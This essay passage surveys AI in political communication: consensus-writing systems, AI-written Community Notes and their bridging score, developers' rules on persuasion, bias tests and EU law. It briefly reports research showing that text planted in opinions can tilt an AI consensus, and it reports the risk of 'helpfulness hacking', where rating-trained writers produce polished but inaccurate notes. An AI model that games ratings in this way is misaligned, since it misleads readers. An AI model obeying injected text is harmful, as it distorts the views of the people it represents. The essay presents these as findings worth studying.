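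The system does not check facts. The developers point out that other democratic processes share this weakness, and that organizers can provide expert testimony or balanced briefing papers. In the essay they also propose an AI that answers factual questions during the discussion, but warn that it could silence minority views or lead people to a predetermined conclusion. Organizers of a local consultation would probably do better to prepare a short briefing that both camps approve, because automated fact-checkers work worst on claims that nobody has checked before.

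### Later tests, deployments and attacks

No one appears to have independently replicated the experiments with human groups. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) describes such systems as small, tightly controlled and difficult to scale up to real consultations.

A communicator could imitate the system by pasting a set of opinions into an ordinary chatbot, but the result may be less fair. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions from Americans and found that their summaries tended to underrepresent minority views. AI judges also poorly predicted how people would rate the summaries, with correlations no higher than 0.4, while a small model the researchers trained on human ratings reached about 0.48. Tessler and colleagues also found that their specially trained system outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only been given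 instructions. Today's models may have closed that gap, but a communicator should not assume they have.

Unlike the Habermas Machine, Habermolt lets AI agents take part on behalf of absent users. Each agent interviews its user, then writes opinions and ranks statements on its own. By May 2026, the platform had hosted 140 discussions. In one, 36 of 54 opinions that agents had written on their own began with "Technical safety governance is". Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that AI agents replaying human discussions reached full agreement more often than the people had. Agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence of agreement among the people they represent.

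Some people may also prefer not to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it. If the people who distrust AI stay away, the group statement will omit their views.

Others may join to distort the result. In *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero, Contet and colleagues (2025) found that text planted in an opinion can tilt an AI-written consensus, especially when the group is evenly divided, and that defenses only partly prevent this. The Habermas Machine's developers also acknowledge that it relies on people to state their opinions sincerely.

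### What a communicator could use it for

A group statement would be most useful to the bus campaigner before the county has written the measure. A mixed group of residents might agree on better buses and a fairer way to pay for them, and the county could then draft a proposal based on that agreement. Once the sales tax is on the ballot, the same statement could lose the campaign votes by drawing attention to the tax's main weakness. The campaigner could still learn from the members' criticisms which sentences opponents consider unfair.

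A health official could collect residents' opinions about a new vaccination clinic and publish a statement of what they agree on and what they still dispute. The official would need to add the medical facts, since residents might agree on something false.

Political parties could use similar tools to describe their own disagreements. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used parliamentary records to simulate Swiss lawmakers and had them deliberate, to examine whether the resulting statements would cover a wider range of a party's internal views than its official communications do. If they do, a party's press office could use such a statement to check whether a draft ignores some members, even if the party did not want to publish the statement itself.

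In all these cases, the communicator's audience is larger than the group that wrote the opinions. The experiments measured changes of opinion only among people who took part, so nobody knows whether reading the statement would bring other voters closer together. The communicator can also influence the result by choosing who joins the group. A campaign could invite three supporters and two opponents, publish the majority's favorite statement and call it common ground. Sætra warns that people may question such a text less because they think of AI as neutral. Readers could judge the statement better if the campaign also published how it chose the members and how each side voted.

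## AI-written Community Notes on X

On X, volunteers add short corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts, and AI now writes about half of the notes that readers see. A note appears only if it earns a high bridging score, which requires approval from people who usually disagree. Anyone who builds an AI to write these notes must therefore aim for notes that both sides will approve. The Habermas Machine has a similar aim, but it predicts the endorsement of a small group, whereas thousands of strangers rate Community Notes.

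### How a note reaches readers

Contributors propose notes and rate one another's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm uses the ratings to decide whether to show a note to everyone, reject it, or leave it waiting for more ratings. Most notes stay waiting. Since September 2025, developers have been able to connect AI writers to the system. The AI can propose notes, but only people can rate them.

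Suppose the bus campaign posts that the county has cut 12 bus routes. A contributor could propose a note explaining that the county merged them into fewer lines with more frequent service. When the program began in 2021 as Birdwatch, the platform showed a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful. A camp that supplied most of the raters could push through notes the other camp thought unfair. The platform replaced this rule with a bridging score in early 2022.

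Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) give the fullest account of bridging in *Bridging Systems*. They define it as increasing "mutual understanding and trust across divides", and contrast it with ranking posts by clicks and comments, which can reward provocation. Since nobody can measure trust for every post, they look for signals that might stand in for it. One is "diverse approval", meaning support from people who would normally disagree with the author. YourView, an Australian discussion site, used it in 2013 to give commenters more credibility when their opponents supported what they wrote. Ovadya and Thorburn cite Community Notes as another example.

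### The bridging score

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that they developed at Twitter. It treats a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0 (a later version counts "somewhat helpful" as 0.5), and predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of rater *u*.
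- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.
- i_n is the helpfulness of note *n* that the other terms leave unexplained. This is its bridging score.

Nobody tells the algorithm which party a rater supports. It infers viewpoints from past ratings, so two people who keep disagreeing end up with opposite signs. It chooses all the values together by minimizing the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty on large values:

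Σ (actual − predicted)² + 0.15 (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 (f_u² + f_n²)

The penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoints. The algorithm therefore attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where possible, and a note gets a high score only if its approval is too broad to be explained that way. In the original version, notes that scored 0.40 or more appeared, and the algorithm rejected those that scored −0.08 or less.

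Suppose two notes on the campaign's post both correct the claim about the routes. Note A also calls the campaigners liars, while note B links to the new timetable. Let μ be 0.2 and every i_u be 0. Raters who oppose the tax have a viewpoint of +1, and those who support it have −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging score, i_n | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Viewpoint, f_n | 0.6 | 0 |
| Predicted rating from opponents of the tax | 0.9 | 0.7 |
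| Predicted rating from supporters of the tax | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average if 90% of raters oppose the tax | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Average if the camps are equal | 0.30 | 0.70 |

(The formula is a simple sum, so it can give a rating below zero, which means a firm "not helpful".) When opponents outnumber supporters nine to one, note A has the higher average. But only note B clears the 0.40 threshold, and its average is the same whichever camp rates it.

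In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021, notes chosen by the new algorithm made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. The new algorithm's notes also scored higher on perceived helpfulness, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. In a second survey, the effect on agreement was smaller, at 26%. The platform also randomly hid notes from some users, and those who saw the notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts they were attached to.

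### Training on community feedback

Human contributors are often too slow. Notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, but a typical post gets half its reposts within about six hours (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). Only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever display one.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), a June 2025 paper by academics and X employees, proposed letting AI write notes and learn from the ratings. The paper calls this method reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model predicts how several types of raters with different viewpoints would rate a draft. The system calculates a bridging score from those predictions and trains the writing model to raise it. A reward model that predicted only the average rating would favor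 a note that appealed to just one camp whenever that camp supplied most of the ratings.

The company's own AI writer puts at least part of this proposal into practice. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system as members of the Community Notes team at SpaceXAI, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The system uses both a standard version of the company's Grok model and a custom version trained on "what people previously found helpful". They do not specify whether the training reward was a predicted bridging score, so it is unclear how closely they followed the 2025 proposal.

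Much of the system consists of filters that predict the raters' verdict:

1. One model estimates which posts are likely to end up with a visible note, and the system skips many of the others.
2. Each writing model drafts up to three notes, and another model picks the draft that best addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.
3. Further models reject drafts that raters would probably find unhelpful, that repeat recent mistakes, or whose sources do not match a picture or video in the post.
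4. After publication, a model checks incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. It takes into account which viewpoints the ratings come from.

In June 2026, the system submitted notes for only 12% to 30% of the posts for which it had drafted one, depending on how widely users had questioned the posts. Raters then approved notes on 8% to 11% of the posts with submitted notes.

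Every AI writer also has a daily quota that depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes shown minus the number rejected, divided by all its notes. An AI with 18 of its last 100 notes shown and three rejected has a hit rate of 15%, which allows 200 notes a day. A rate of 10% allows 50, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. At human writers' rates of 10.4% shown and 9.0% rejected, an AI could write about five notes a day. A developer who wants to publish many notes therefore has to optimize for the bridging score, with or without special training.

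### How much the AI writes

Miller and colleagues report that the company's writer produced 41% of all notes proposed from 2 to 29 June 2026. It accounted for 52% of the notes shown and 55% of their views, but used only 22% of the ratings. It was first 60% of the time on posts where it competed with another writer. It also proposed notes on posts where people had not. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had no note proposed by a human, while 30% had none proposed by an AI.

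The team has an obvious interest in these results, although the notes, ratings and scoring code are public. Others have found similar growth. The news outlet Indicator found that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of the notes visible in the first three weeks of May 2026. The system needs fewer ratings partly because it picks promising posts and deletes failing notes early, so this result does not show that the AI writes better than people.

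Other AI writers also did well before the company's system reached this scale. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026, when AI wrote 7.4% of all notes. Raters approved 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. The gap was wider for political notes, where the rates were 15.8% and 5.7%. These rates are not directly comparable, because the AI writers worked from lists of posts that users had already questioned, while people can write about any post.

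### An independent field test

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 AI-written notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. The AI system used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to decide whether a note was needed and to draft it. It published its notes from November 2025 to January 2026, and the platform labeled them as AI-written.

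This time raters approved a smaller share of the AI notes, 13.1% compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Timing explains at least part of the difference. The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, and where both kinds of note existed, the human one came first 66% of the time. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note. A note with few ratings is less likely to reach the threshold, because the penalty in the formula pulls its score toward zero until enough ratings outweigh it.

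Individual ratings were more favorable to the AI. Neutral and left-leaning raters both scored its notes about 10 points higher than human notes on a 0–100 scale. Among right-leaning raters the advantage was only about one point, which could be chance. Li and Bakker's abstract describes more positive ratings "across raters with different political viewpoints". The simple averages in all three groups support that description, but right-leaning raters contributed little to the overall advantage.

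The other main analysis estimates how the AI notes' advantage changes with a rater's viewpoint, *f*, which is negative for left-leaning raters and positive for right-leaning ones. On a 0–1 scale, the advantage is 0.104 − 0.087*f* − 0.190*f*², which falls to zero at about *f* = 0.55 on the right and *f* = −1 on the left. Strongly right-leaning raters therefore seem to have preferred the human notes, though a fitted curve is least reliable at its ends.

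To remove the effect of timing, the researchers recalculated the bridging scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes had a small advantage, averaging 0.21 compared with 0.18 for the human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the rest.

The reasons raters gave suggest that the AI notes' advantage came from sourcing and tone. Raters were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources (58% against 51%) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15% against 22%). They marked both kinds of note as incorrect about equally often.

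### Human suggestions on AI drafts

People can also help revise a note before it appears. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then rewrites in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

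Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticized a source, but only 1% of those that expressed a moral or personal judgment. The bridging score usually rose over the revisions, though often with setbacks. It rose most after suggestions that challenged a claim. It rose less when a suggestion came from someone with an extreme viewpoint, as one would expect if such people push the wording toward their own side. The analysis of these gains covers only 285 revisions, and Grok chose which suggestions to adopt, so it cannot show that a given type of suggestion caused them.

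Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached the threshold, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The main problem was probably a shortage of ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. Each revision therefore needed approval from a largely new group. De and colleagues suggest carrying earlier ratings forward and notifying people when a note they rated has changed.

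### Notes that please raters but are wrong

Like the Habermas Machine, the formula does not measure accuracy, so a note that repeats a mistake both camps share can earn a high score. Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that an AI trained on ratings might learn "helpfulness hacking", or writing polished but inaccurate notes that raters approve. Wen and colleagues found this pattern when they trained small models on human approval.

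Contributors catch some errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes AI drafts that didn't seem to reflect the fact that Donald Trump was serving a second term, and contributors blocked them. Contributors also never approved an AI draft that wrongly claimed a video of the October 2025 "No Kings" protests came from 2017. But screenshots of that draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. A bridging score can't prevent this kind of harm, because contributors have to see a draft before they rate it.

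It is harder to know how many false notes get through. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it appeared in 2024, before AI could write notes. Approval rates can't show how many visible AI notes are false. An audit would need experts to check a random sample of them, since automated fact-checkers have their own blind spots.

The score is also less informative if raters try to guess the outcome. Since September 2022, new contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdicts. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,202 people who rated notes before and after the change. The correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters from the smaller camp moved toward the larger one.

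Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. Raters may instead have become fairer, and a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the two explanations. But if some raters approve notes to match the expected verdict, the algorithm will count their votes as agreement across camps. The researchers propose giving more weight to people who rate consistently once their viewpoint is taken into account, even if they often disagree with the majority.

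### Bland wording and unnecessary corrections

Li and colleagues also worried that AI notes would converge on a style that is "optimally inoffensive". Raters in the field test rewarded neutral language, which gives some reason for concern, but nobody seems to have measured whether notes are becoming more alike. The AI notes in that test were also longer and harder to read than the human ones.

Bland wording does little harm to a correction, because readers mainly need the facts and a source. It would hurt a campaigner more. Opponents of a sales tax are unlikely to approve of a letter asking people to vote for it, however polite the letter is. An assistant that rewrote the whole letter to raise its bridging score might therefore remove the request. The campaigner could instead apply the score only to the factual passages and the description of opponents.

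AI writers also correct posts that don't need it. In R Street's data, raters gave "note not needed" as a reason in 51% of the unhelpful ratings of AI notes, compared with 42% for human notes. One AI accurately identified the origin of a character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke. Li and Bakker found the same weakness in their own AI writer, even though they had designed it to watch for satire.

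### Silence where the camps disagree

A bridging score often leaves the most divisive posts without a note. A note that most raters like stays hidden if nearly all its support comes from one side. This protects readers from partisan corrections, but it also lets a party's supporters keep an accurate note off a false post by consistently rating the note unhelpful.

AI writers might reduce this problem, given their higher approval rate for political notes. But the quota gives their developers a reason to avoid posts on which the camps are unlikely to agree. The largest list of candidate posts included 73% of the posts that eventually displayed a human-written note, but the company's filter for choosing posts reduced that share to 56%. Miller and colleagues do not report how many of the discarded posts were political.

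The rules for human contributors may have a similar effect. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that controversial posts received fewer notes relative to other posts after the 2022 change. Readers cannot tell whether a post has no note because it is accurate, nobody checked it, or the two camps disagreed.

### Whether cross-camp approval lowers polarization

So far, the evidence shows only that a bridging score avoids rewarding some divisive writing. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that only limited evidence supports treating approval from diverse groups as a sign of bridging. Two groups can agree that a note is helpful without coming to trust each other.

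Bertani and colleagues come closest to testing the effect on polarization. They compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the switch from the 84% rule. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less divided into two camps, and a measure of how neatly their ratings split them into opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The same was true of people who contributed in both periods. But the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%.

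The researchers suggest that people may have rated more notes unhelpful because this was an easy way to earn the right to write notes. That can explain little of the increase, since Alimohammadi and colleagues date the requirement to earn this right to September 2022, the last month of the data. Other changes on the platform could also have affected both results. The study covers the volunteers who write and rate notes, a tiny and unusual part of the audience.

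The best evidence on how notes affect ordinary readers concerns their beliefs. Wojcik and colleagues found no significant difference in the effects on Democrats and Republicans. Suppose 50% of one party's supporters and 20% of the other's believe a false claim, and a note reduces both figures by 26%, to 37% and about 15%. The gap then narrows from 30 points to 22. Notes could therefore bring the parties closer together on a fact, though the parties might still disagree as much as before about what to do.

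Notes could even increase hostility. Seeing that an opponent's post was corrected as false may make a reader think worse of the opponent's whole party. A correction to a post from the reader's own side might lower affective polarization, but by making the reader like that side less. Neither effect would change a note's bridging score, because raters judge whether the note is helpful, not how it makes them feel about other people.

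X could test directly whether notes that both camps approve also make the camps like each other more. In 2022, the platform randomly hid notes from some users and recorded what they liked and reposted. It could repeat the experiment and, some weeks later, ask users who saw the notes and users who didn't to rate each party on a feeling thermometer.

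## What developers' rules and laws allow, tested on three requests

X requires approval from both camps before it shows a note. An ordinary writing assistant works for a single communicator, so the limits on what it writes come mostly from its developer's rules and from the law. Three requests show where those limits fall:

- A county health official wants a leaflet urging parents to vaccinate their children against measles.
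- The campaigner wants a one-sided letter asking voters to approve the sales tax for buses.
- An organizer wants a call to protest at the county offices. Half the county's buses have had no working wheelchair ramp for three years, and officials have ignored every complaint. The protest will set riders, drivers and officials against one another.

### Whose instructions count

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks the instructions they receive. The "root" rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's own settings come next, then instructions from businesses that build products on the models, then instructions from users. Many of the other rules are defaults that a business or user can change.

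This ranking doesn't include the audience. Voters who receive the bus letter can't instruct the assistant, so they depend on the root rules and whatever defaults the campaigner leaves in place.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version of the Model Spec organized around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines and essentially the same ranking. The rules on politics discussed below come from the 2025 version.

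OpenAI used to be warier of persuasion. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults in the original 2024 Model Spec. By 2025, the company had narrowed this to a ban on steering users toward the assistant's own agenda, and noted that "most persuasion is permitted by request".

### Persuasion, honesty and hostility

OpenAI wants its models to argue for almost any position on request. Its examples include an essay in favor of limiting buildings to three stories, a speech for an election candidate, and an argument that Stalin was a good leader, which also mentions the millions of deaths.

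The main limit is a root rule against content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. The assistant should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities, or posts that use young Britons' economic worries to turn them against their government. It should not tailor political arguments even to users who describe themselves and ask to have their minds changed, because anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate.

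This rule does little to limit how persuasive chatbots can be, since personal information made them only slightly more persuasive in the British experiments. The better reason for the rule is that exploiting someone's insecurities is manipulative even if it fails to persuade them.

The rules protect honesty less strongly. By default, the assistant should not mislead users or third parties by making false statements or withholding important information, but a user can override this with an explicit instruction. The accuracy constraint that reduced a chatbot's power to spread conspiracy theories is therefore optional under these rules, although OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead others may break its separate usage policies.

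The rules address hostility between political camps even less. A root rule forbids hateful content about groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or disability, but opponents of a sales tax are not such a group. A default rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals no longer applies when the user asks for such abuse. The campaigner could therefore probably keep the accusation that opponents don't care how the elderly get to a doctor.

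An assistant that quietly deleted the accusation might even break the ban on having its own agenda. The new version suggests a better approach in a passage, quoted by Mowshowitz, about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The assistant can point out what the user may have overlooked, but should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. It could warn the campaigner that the accusation may offend undecided voters, suggest another sentence and let the campaigner choose.

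AI models do not always follow their developers' written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time. Both models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current products.

### Campaigning at scale

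A different rule applies to the bus letter. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans everyone, including volunteers, from using the company's products to create or distribute "scaled" messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban covers campaign emails and texts, public campaign chatbots, and messages tailored to groups of voters, even if a person reviews them before they are sent. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) confirmed the ban two weeks before the American midterms.

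The campaigner may still ask for a speech, a script or talking points that a person will deliver. Mailing a letter to every voter in the county would almost certainly break the campaigning rule, but reading the same paragraphs aloud at a town meeting would not. The rule applies regardless of accuracy, so it prohibits even a scrupulously fair mass mailing but allows a speech that leaves out the merged bus routes.

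The restriction is also hard to enforce through the model, because the model receives the request for a persuasive letter but not the mailing list. OpenAI acknowledges the same difficulty with spam and scams, which depend on what people do with a text afterward, and handles them mainly outside the model. A campaigner who breaks the rule may therefore get the letter and later lose access to the account.

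OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary limit on volume. But campaigns that text voters with chatbots can use another company's model or run their own.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy is looser on this point. It allows political writing but prohibits deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting voters for campaigns. It would probably allow the bus letter if the letter went to everyone and was not deceptive.

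Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic tells Claude to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and not to influence people in ways it would be uncomfortable disclosing. Writing persuasively at a user's request does not count as lying, but Claude should not deceive third parties on a user's behalf. This protects the audience more than a default the communicator can switch off, though Claude has to judge when a one-sided letter becomes deceptive.

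On contested political questions, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced information, use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions to itself. Claude should also be able to make the strongest case for views it doesn't hold. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly even if some people dislike the answer.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices when the purpose is to deceive. Its guidelines for the Gemini app call for a range of views when users ask for an opinion without sharing their own. None of the three companies makes reducing hostility between political camps a general goal for persuasive writing.

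### How developers test even-handedness

A developer whose assistant serves both sides of the bus measure needs to know whether it serves them equally well. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which a model does the same task for two opposing sides, such as defending the Republican and then the Democratic approach to health care. A grading model compares the two answers for depth, quality of evidence and hedging. It also records refusals and whether each answer acknowledges opposing views.

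The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. The main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the tested models, so small differences between the top models mean little.

Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. A higher rate is not always better for a communicator, because someone who asks for a one-sided letter may not want the other side's case in it, although readers might.

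OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests answers to questions instead of paired essays. It has about 500 prompts, with each of 100 topics worded in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
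- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal prompts pulled answers furthest from neutrality. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. OpenAI still cited this evaluation in its plans for the 2026 elections. However, the scores both companies published are for models they have since replaced.

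An even-handed assistant can still be hostile or inaccurate. It could pass Anthropic's test by writing two equally fluent and equally nasty letters, one accusing the tax's opponents of not caring about the elderly and the other accusing its supporters of not caring about the poor. To argue equally well for and against the measles vaccine, it would have to leave out evidence or invent some.

### European law

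The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban covers systems that have this effect as well as those built to produce it.

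If the bus measure were a local referendum in an EU country, a misleading letter would probably not meet this test, because a slightly higher sales tax is hard to call significant harm. A chatbot that invented side effects to frighten parents away from the measles vaccine would come much closer to meeting it.

Separate EU rules on political advertising have applied in full since October 2025. Each political advertisement must carry a label and name its sponsor, and readers must be able to find out what it cost and whether the sponsor targeted them. Online targeting with personal data requires explicit consent, and advertisers may not profile people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or political opinion. Google and Meta responded by no longer selling political advertising in the EU.

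These rules would cover a paid campaign for the bus measure, but not an opinion that someone posts in a personal capacity. They help readers see who is trying to persuade them. They don't require an advertisement to be fair to opponents, so a correctly labeled attack ad remains legal unless it breaks another law.

### What each aim would produce

| Request | Written to persuade | Written to lower hostility | Do OpenAI's rules allow it? |
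|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination leaflet | The dangers of measles, how well the vaccine works and where to get it | The same facts, with answers to common worries and no scorn for hesitant parents | Yes |
| Letter on the bus measure | The route cuts and what the tax would buy, plus the accusation if it wins votes | The same request for a yes vote, with the opponents' real reason in place of the accusation | Not as a mass mailing, but yes as a speech |
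| Call to protest | The missing ramps, the ignored complaints and the names of the officials responsible | The same grievance and demand, without claims that the officials despise disabled people | Probably, unless it targets a demographic group |

The two aims conflict least over the leaflet. Scorn is unlikely to win over a hesitant parent, so an official who wants more vaccinations has little reason to include it. But an assistant set only to persuade might leave out that the vaccine can cause a fever, and parents who learned this after the injection might trust the next leaflet less. OpenAI's default for medical topics is that the assistant should inform people and refer them to a professional where appropriate.

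The leaflet could become political if the official used it to ask parents to support a law requiring vaccination. The rule against targeted political manipulation might then apply, because parents of young children are a demographic group.

The protest raises a similar problem. It doesn't involve a candidate, party or ballot measure, so the campaigning rule doesn't clearly apply, although OpenAI also prohibits lobbying and the protesters want the county to act. The organizer would naturally address disabled riders, since they have the grievance. The root rule forbids content designed to "manipulate" a demographic group, and an honest appeal to people's shared interests isn't manipulation in the ordinary sense. But OpenAI explains the rule as a restriction on political messaging for specific audiences, so a cautious model could refuse to help the organizer.

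The assistant should also refuse to help plan anything illegal. If the organizer wanted to block the buses, OpenAI's rule against facilitating illicit behavior would probably apply to that part of the request, even though protests of this kind have long included civil disobedience.

### The case for persuasion

The argument for letting the communicator decide has three premises:

1. Advocacy is a legitimate part of public life.
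2. Communicators are entitled to choose the goals of their own messages.
3. Cheap help allows people with little money to compete with people who have more.
4. Therefore, an assistant should make a message as persuasive as its communicator wants.

It is hard to deny that advocacy is legitimate, since voters expect a campaign letter to take a side and the other campaign can send its own. But these reasons justify only persuasion that readers can recognize and assess. They don't justify a letter that hides the merged bus routes, because readers can't tell that something is missing.

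OpenAI gives the main reason to let communicators choose their own goals. In a 2026 post on its approach, the company says benefiting humanity is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously", because it values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom. An assistant that replaced the campaigner's goal with social harmony would be making a political choice for millions of users at once. But choosing the goal doesn't entitle the campaigner to mislead others in pursuit of it, whether the copy is written by an assistant or a human.

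The claim that AI assistants help poorer campaigns compete with richer ones is empirical, and only partly convincing. A volunteer group can now get a draft that once required a consultant, but it still has to pay for postage. OpenAI's campaigning rule weakens the benefit further, because a rich campaign that loses access to the assistant can return to its consultants, and a volunteer group has none.

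### The case for lowering hostility

The opposing argument starts from the people who receive the message:

1. The audience did not agree to the AI's instructions.
2. People outside the exchange bear part of the cost of hostile messages.
3. Each side has a reason to match its rival's hostility.
4. Therefore, an assistant should lower hostility even when its communicator has not asked for that.

Lack of consent is the weakest premise on its own, since nobody consents to a letter from a human campaigner. It has more force when the audience can't tell that someone has chosen which side the AI argues. OpenAI allows a business to make its chatbot argue against affirmative action, and acknowledges that users may not know this. That is a good reason to tell users, but telling them wouldn't make the chatbot less hostile.

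The harm to outsiders is a stronger point. The campaigner gains votes from an accusation, while relatives and neighbors on both sides of the issue live with the resentment. Economists make the same argument about pollution. But the size of the harm is uncertain, because experiments in the United States have found little sign that reducing partisan hostility protects democracy, and the reductions usually fade within weeks.

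Campaigns might not stop escalating by themselves. Suppose an accusation wins two points of the vote for a side that uses it alone, and the gains cancel out if both sides use one. Each accusation also raises hostility by three points. Whatever its rival does, each campaign gets two points more by attacking than by holding back. Both therefore attack, the vote ends where it started, and hostility is six points higher.

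A developer that serves both campaigns could prevent this by softening accusations for both. But either campaign could switch to another model. The reasoning also holds only if accusations win over real voters, and El and Zou's experiment used simulated ones.

### When conflict serves a purpose

Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor object to treating polarization as a harm in itself. In *A review and provocation* (2024), they argue that research on polarization often ignores inequality and treats opposing groups as equivalent, even when one group wants equal rights and the other wants to keep its advantages. Movements for racial justice can polarize a society because they challenge an unjust order. Shortly before the 1963 March on Washington, a Gallup poll found that far more Americans viewed the march unfavorably than favorably.

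A feeling thermometer would record disabled riders' anger at county officials during the protest as an increase in hostility, but it would record nothing if the riders stayed at home, unable to board a bus. An assistant trained to improve that score would learn to favor letters of complaint over protests, and to favor no complaint at all over either.

OpenAI accepts a version of this objection. Its rules describe refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as "itself a form of agenda" that endorses the status quo. Softening every protest until nobody minds it would endorse the status quo in much the same way.

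The political theorist Chantal Mouffe defends conflict for a different reason. In *On the Political* (2005), she argues that democracy needs real alternatives and strong collective loyalties, and that under a politics of consensus, conflicts return in more dangerous forms. She wants politics to turn enemies, whom people want to destroy, into adversaries, whose right to defend their ideas people accept.

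One reply based on that distinction is that an assistant can try to reduce contempt for opponents (affective polarization) without trying to reduce the disagreement itself (issue polarization). The organizer could keep the demand, the deadline and the officials' names, and drop only the claim that the officials despise disabled people, unless there is evidence for it.

The reply doesn't fully answer Kreiss and McGregor. Accurate blame also makes people angry, and a reader who learns that an official ignored three years of complaints will probably think less of that official. An assistant should not remove the fact to prevent the anger. It would need to distinguish hostility based on a true account of what someone did from hostility based on insults or made-up claims, and a feeling thermometer doesn't measure that difference.

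False balance is the related risk that an assistant gives a weak position equal space to avoid conflict. OpenAI asks its models to give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and supporting evidence, and to avoid false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists. This guidance works well for the leaflet, because the evidence for the measles vaccine is overwhelming. It helps less when acceptance and evidence favor different views, as they can when most residents are comfortable with an injustice.

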